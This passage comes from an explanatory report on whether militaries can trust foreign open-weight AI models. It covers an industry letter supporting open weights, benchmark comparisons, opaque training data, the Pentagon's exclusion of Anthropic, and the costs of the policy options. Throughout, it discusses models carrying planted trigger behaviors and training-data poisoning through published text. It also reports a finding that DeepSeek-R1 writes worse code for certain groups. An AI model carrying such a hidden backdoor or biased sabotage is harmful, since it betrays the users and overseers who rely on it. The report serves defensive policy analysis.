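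Huang also promoted an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24 (the CNAS commentary gives July 27). It began with 25 signers, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, and had 235 by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signers argue that open weights let customers control their data and avoid dependence on one supplier, and let many outside researchers find and fix flaws. They concede that nobody can recall weights after release.

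The letter never mentions China, so it does not address whether a rival's weights deserve the same trust as an ally's. Its argument about outside researchers is sound for flaws that show up in ordinary use, but much weaker for a planted behavior, which ordinary testing would rarely trigger. Amodei, whose company did not sign, also doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

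Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that commercial interests explain many of these positions. Nvidia sells more chips when more organizations run their own models. Replit, a coding company that signed the letter, builds on other companies' models and wants them to be cheap. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free Chinese ones. Amodei calls a ban protectionist, but he also wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Booz Allen, which sells AI evaluation, advises companies not to use untrusted foreign models for sensitive code without independent testing.

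The signatories' interests do not fully explain their support for the letter, which opposes limits on open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it although they sell mostly closed models. CrowdStrike signed even though it had found that DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code for groups Beijing opposes, so it evidently does not consider that finding reason enough to limit open weights.

### Whether a Western model removes the problem

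Western companies have released stronger open-weight models. The French company Mistral released Large 4 in October 2026, and Amazon released Ergo on December 1. Amazon (2026) compared both with the leading Chinese models (higher scores are better).

| Test | Ergo (US) | Mistral Large 4 (France) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | GLM-5.3 (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 59.1 | 77.9 | 69.5 |
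| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | 46.2 | 30.1 | 63.3 | 36.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 57.8 | 73.3 | 62.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private software tasks) | 65.4 | 39.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 |

In Amazon's full comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public tests, and Ergo won all three of Amazon's private ones. Amazon kept the private tasks out of Ergo's training data, but it drew them from its own businesses, so they may favor a model it designed for similar work. Large 4 trailed Kimi on all twelve tests. A navy that replaced Kimi with Ergo would lose little performance on some tasks and a good deal on others. Ergo was slightly cheaper on Amazon's software tasks, at $1.41 per task against $1.58. But Amazon optimized it for its own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a report that Ergo may at first be hard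 to run elsewhere.

Neither company has a good record of disclosing its training data. For its earlier Nova models, Amazon listed broad categories such as licensed and public data and named the *New York Times* as one source, but did not say whether there were others. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gave it zero on that question. The European Open Source AI Index found no information about the training data of Large 4's predecessor, Mistral Large 3. Unless the two companies have become more open, someone who downloads Ergo or Large 4 knows roughly as little about its training data as someone who downloads Kimi.

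Switching to a Western model removes a developer that Beijing could command, and a developer has more control over a planted behavior than anyone else who might try to plant one. But a Western model can still learn from text that a foreign government has put on the internet. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State media control influences large language models* that government control of the media already affects models' answers through their training data. According to Osmonbekov (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Beijing did not need access to either model's developer to have this effect, and an intelligence service could try to plant a trigger the same way, by publishing text that ends up in training data.

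Willison (2025) therefore sees closed training data as the root problem. Some models, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, come with their training data. A defense ministry that suspected a certain phrase was a trigger could search OLMo's data for it, which it cannot do with Kimi or Ergo. It could still miss a trigger that nobody suspected. The ministry would also give up some capability by using such a model. Willison quotes one of OLMo's own developers, who placed models of this kind a tier below the best Western open-weight models in 2025.

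### Whether national origin is the right test

A model's origin is useful evidence about planted behaviors because it shows which government can give the developer orders. *Regulate, Don't Ban* dismisses judging models by origin as a smokescreen for protectionism, and argues that safety rules good enough for American models are good enough for Chinese ones. That argument is reasonable for harms that tests can measure, but Beijing might gain a great deal from a model that sabotages an American brigade, and Washington has little to gain from one.

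Origin is poor evidence about most other risks. It does not predict how secure a model's code is, as Kimi's results show, and it is unclear for a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned. A military would do better to ask who trained the weights at each stage, which governments could compel those people, and whether staff can check the model's work. It could then approve a model for some tasks but not others. Hussein Abbass, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, made a similar proposal in Rest of World, suggesting that each country rate models for appropriate uses as it rates films.

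### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon treated an American company, Anthropic, as a supply chain risk. Anthropic's Claude had been the first leading AI model on classified US networks. The company's contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses, and the company refused on February 26.

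On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He acted under the same 2018 law that Homeland Security later used against DeepSeek. On March 6, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The Pentagon was slow to remove Anthropic's products. In mid-July, the Air Force told major contractors to purge them from the software they use for weapons and control systems by September 1, or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month, the contractors heard that they could disregard the order for now. The National Security Agency meanwhile kept using Anthropic's Mythos model, which its officials considered important for finding weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. Vincent (2026) reports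 in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that on September 10, after the 180 days had passed, a senior official estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models.

The courts have disagreed about the exclusion. Over the summer, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in a parallel case and found the Pentagon's conduct retaliatory. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials supported the request. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant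 it.

In both Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the fear of Chinese models, a military worries that a supplier's purposes will shape what a model does at a critical moment, and it wants to act without proof of sabotage. Anthropic complains in its petition that the ruling lets the Pentagon exclude contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If the ruling stands, the Pentagon would probably not need to find a trigger in Qwen before excluding it under the same law.

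Anthropic wrote its limits into contracts, where the Pentagon could read and reject them, whereas a planted behavior works only if the user does not know about it. If the Pentagon had held Claude's weights, Anthropic could not have enforced its limits by cutting off access, but holding Qwen's weights gives no protection against a behavior hidden in them. Removing Claude took more than six months even though the Pentagon could trace it through contracts and accounts. A contractor that downloaded Qwen for free may have no such records.

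### What the proposals cost if nobody has planted anything

Rest of World reported in August 2026 that nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model. An assessment of each proposal should therefore consider its drawbacks if no such backdoor exists.

| Proposal | Premise it attacks | Main cost if no planted behavior exists |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Entry into military systems | Losing some strong, cheap models, and searching suppliers' tools for them |
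| Testing, then targeted restrictions | Failure to detect the behavior, and indirectly the rival's willingness to plant it | About $60 million a year, plus the cost of any restrictions |
| Duties for hosts | Entry, mainly of tampered copies, and failure to detect them | Paperwork and legal risk, which would weigh most on small developers |
| Open use with Western alternatives | Entry, but only if users switch | Weaker results on most public tests, and the expense of training the models |

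Testing would waste the least. It would cost less each year than one F-35 fighter and would still show buyers which models are easy to hijack and which repeat Beijing's positions. Excluding Chinese models would also protect a military from some of that slant, but the drawbacks depend heavily on how widely the exclusion applies. The Pentagon can do without Kimi for most work now that Ergo exists. Barring all American companies from using Chinese models would have far greater drawbacks. Uren opposes such a ban partly because Hugging Face needed a Chinese model to investigate its break-in.

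None of the four proposals does much to reduce the risk that a planted behavior survives adaptation and activates in use. A military can reduce that risk itself by keeping a foreign model away from the documents most likely to contain a trigger and from decisions that staff cannot check. If the model has no planted behavior, the military loses some useful work that the model could have done.
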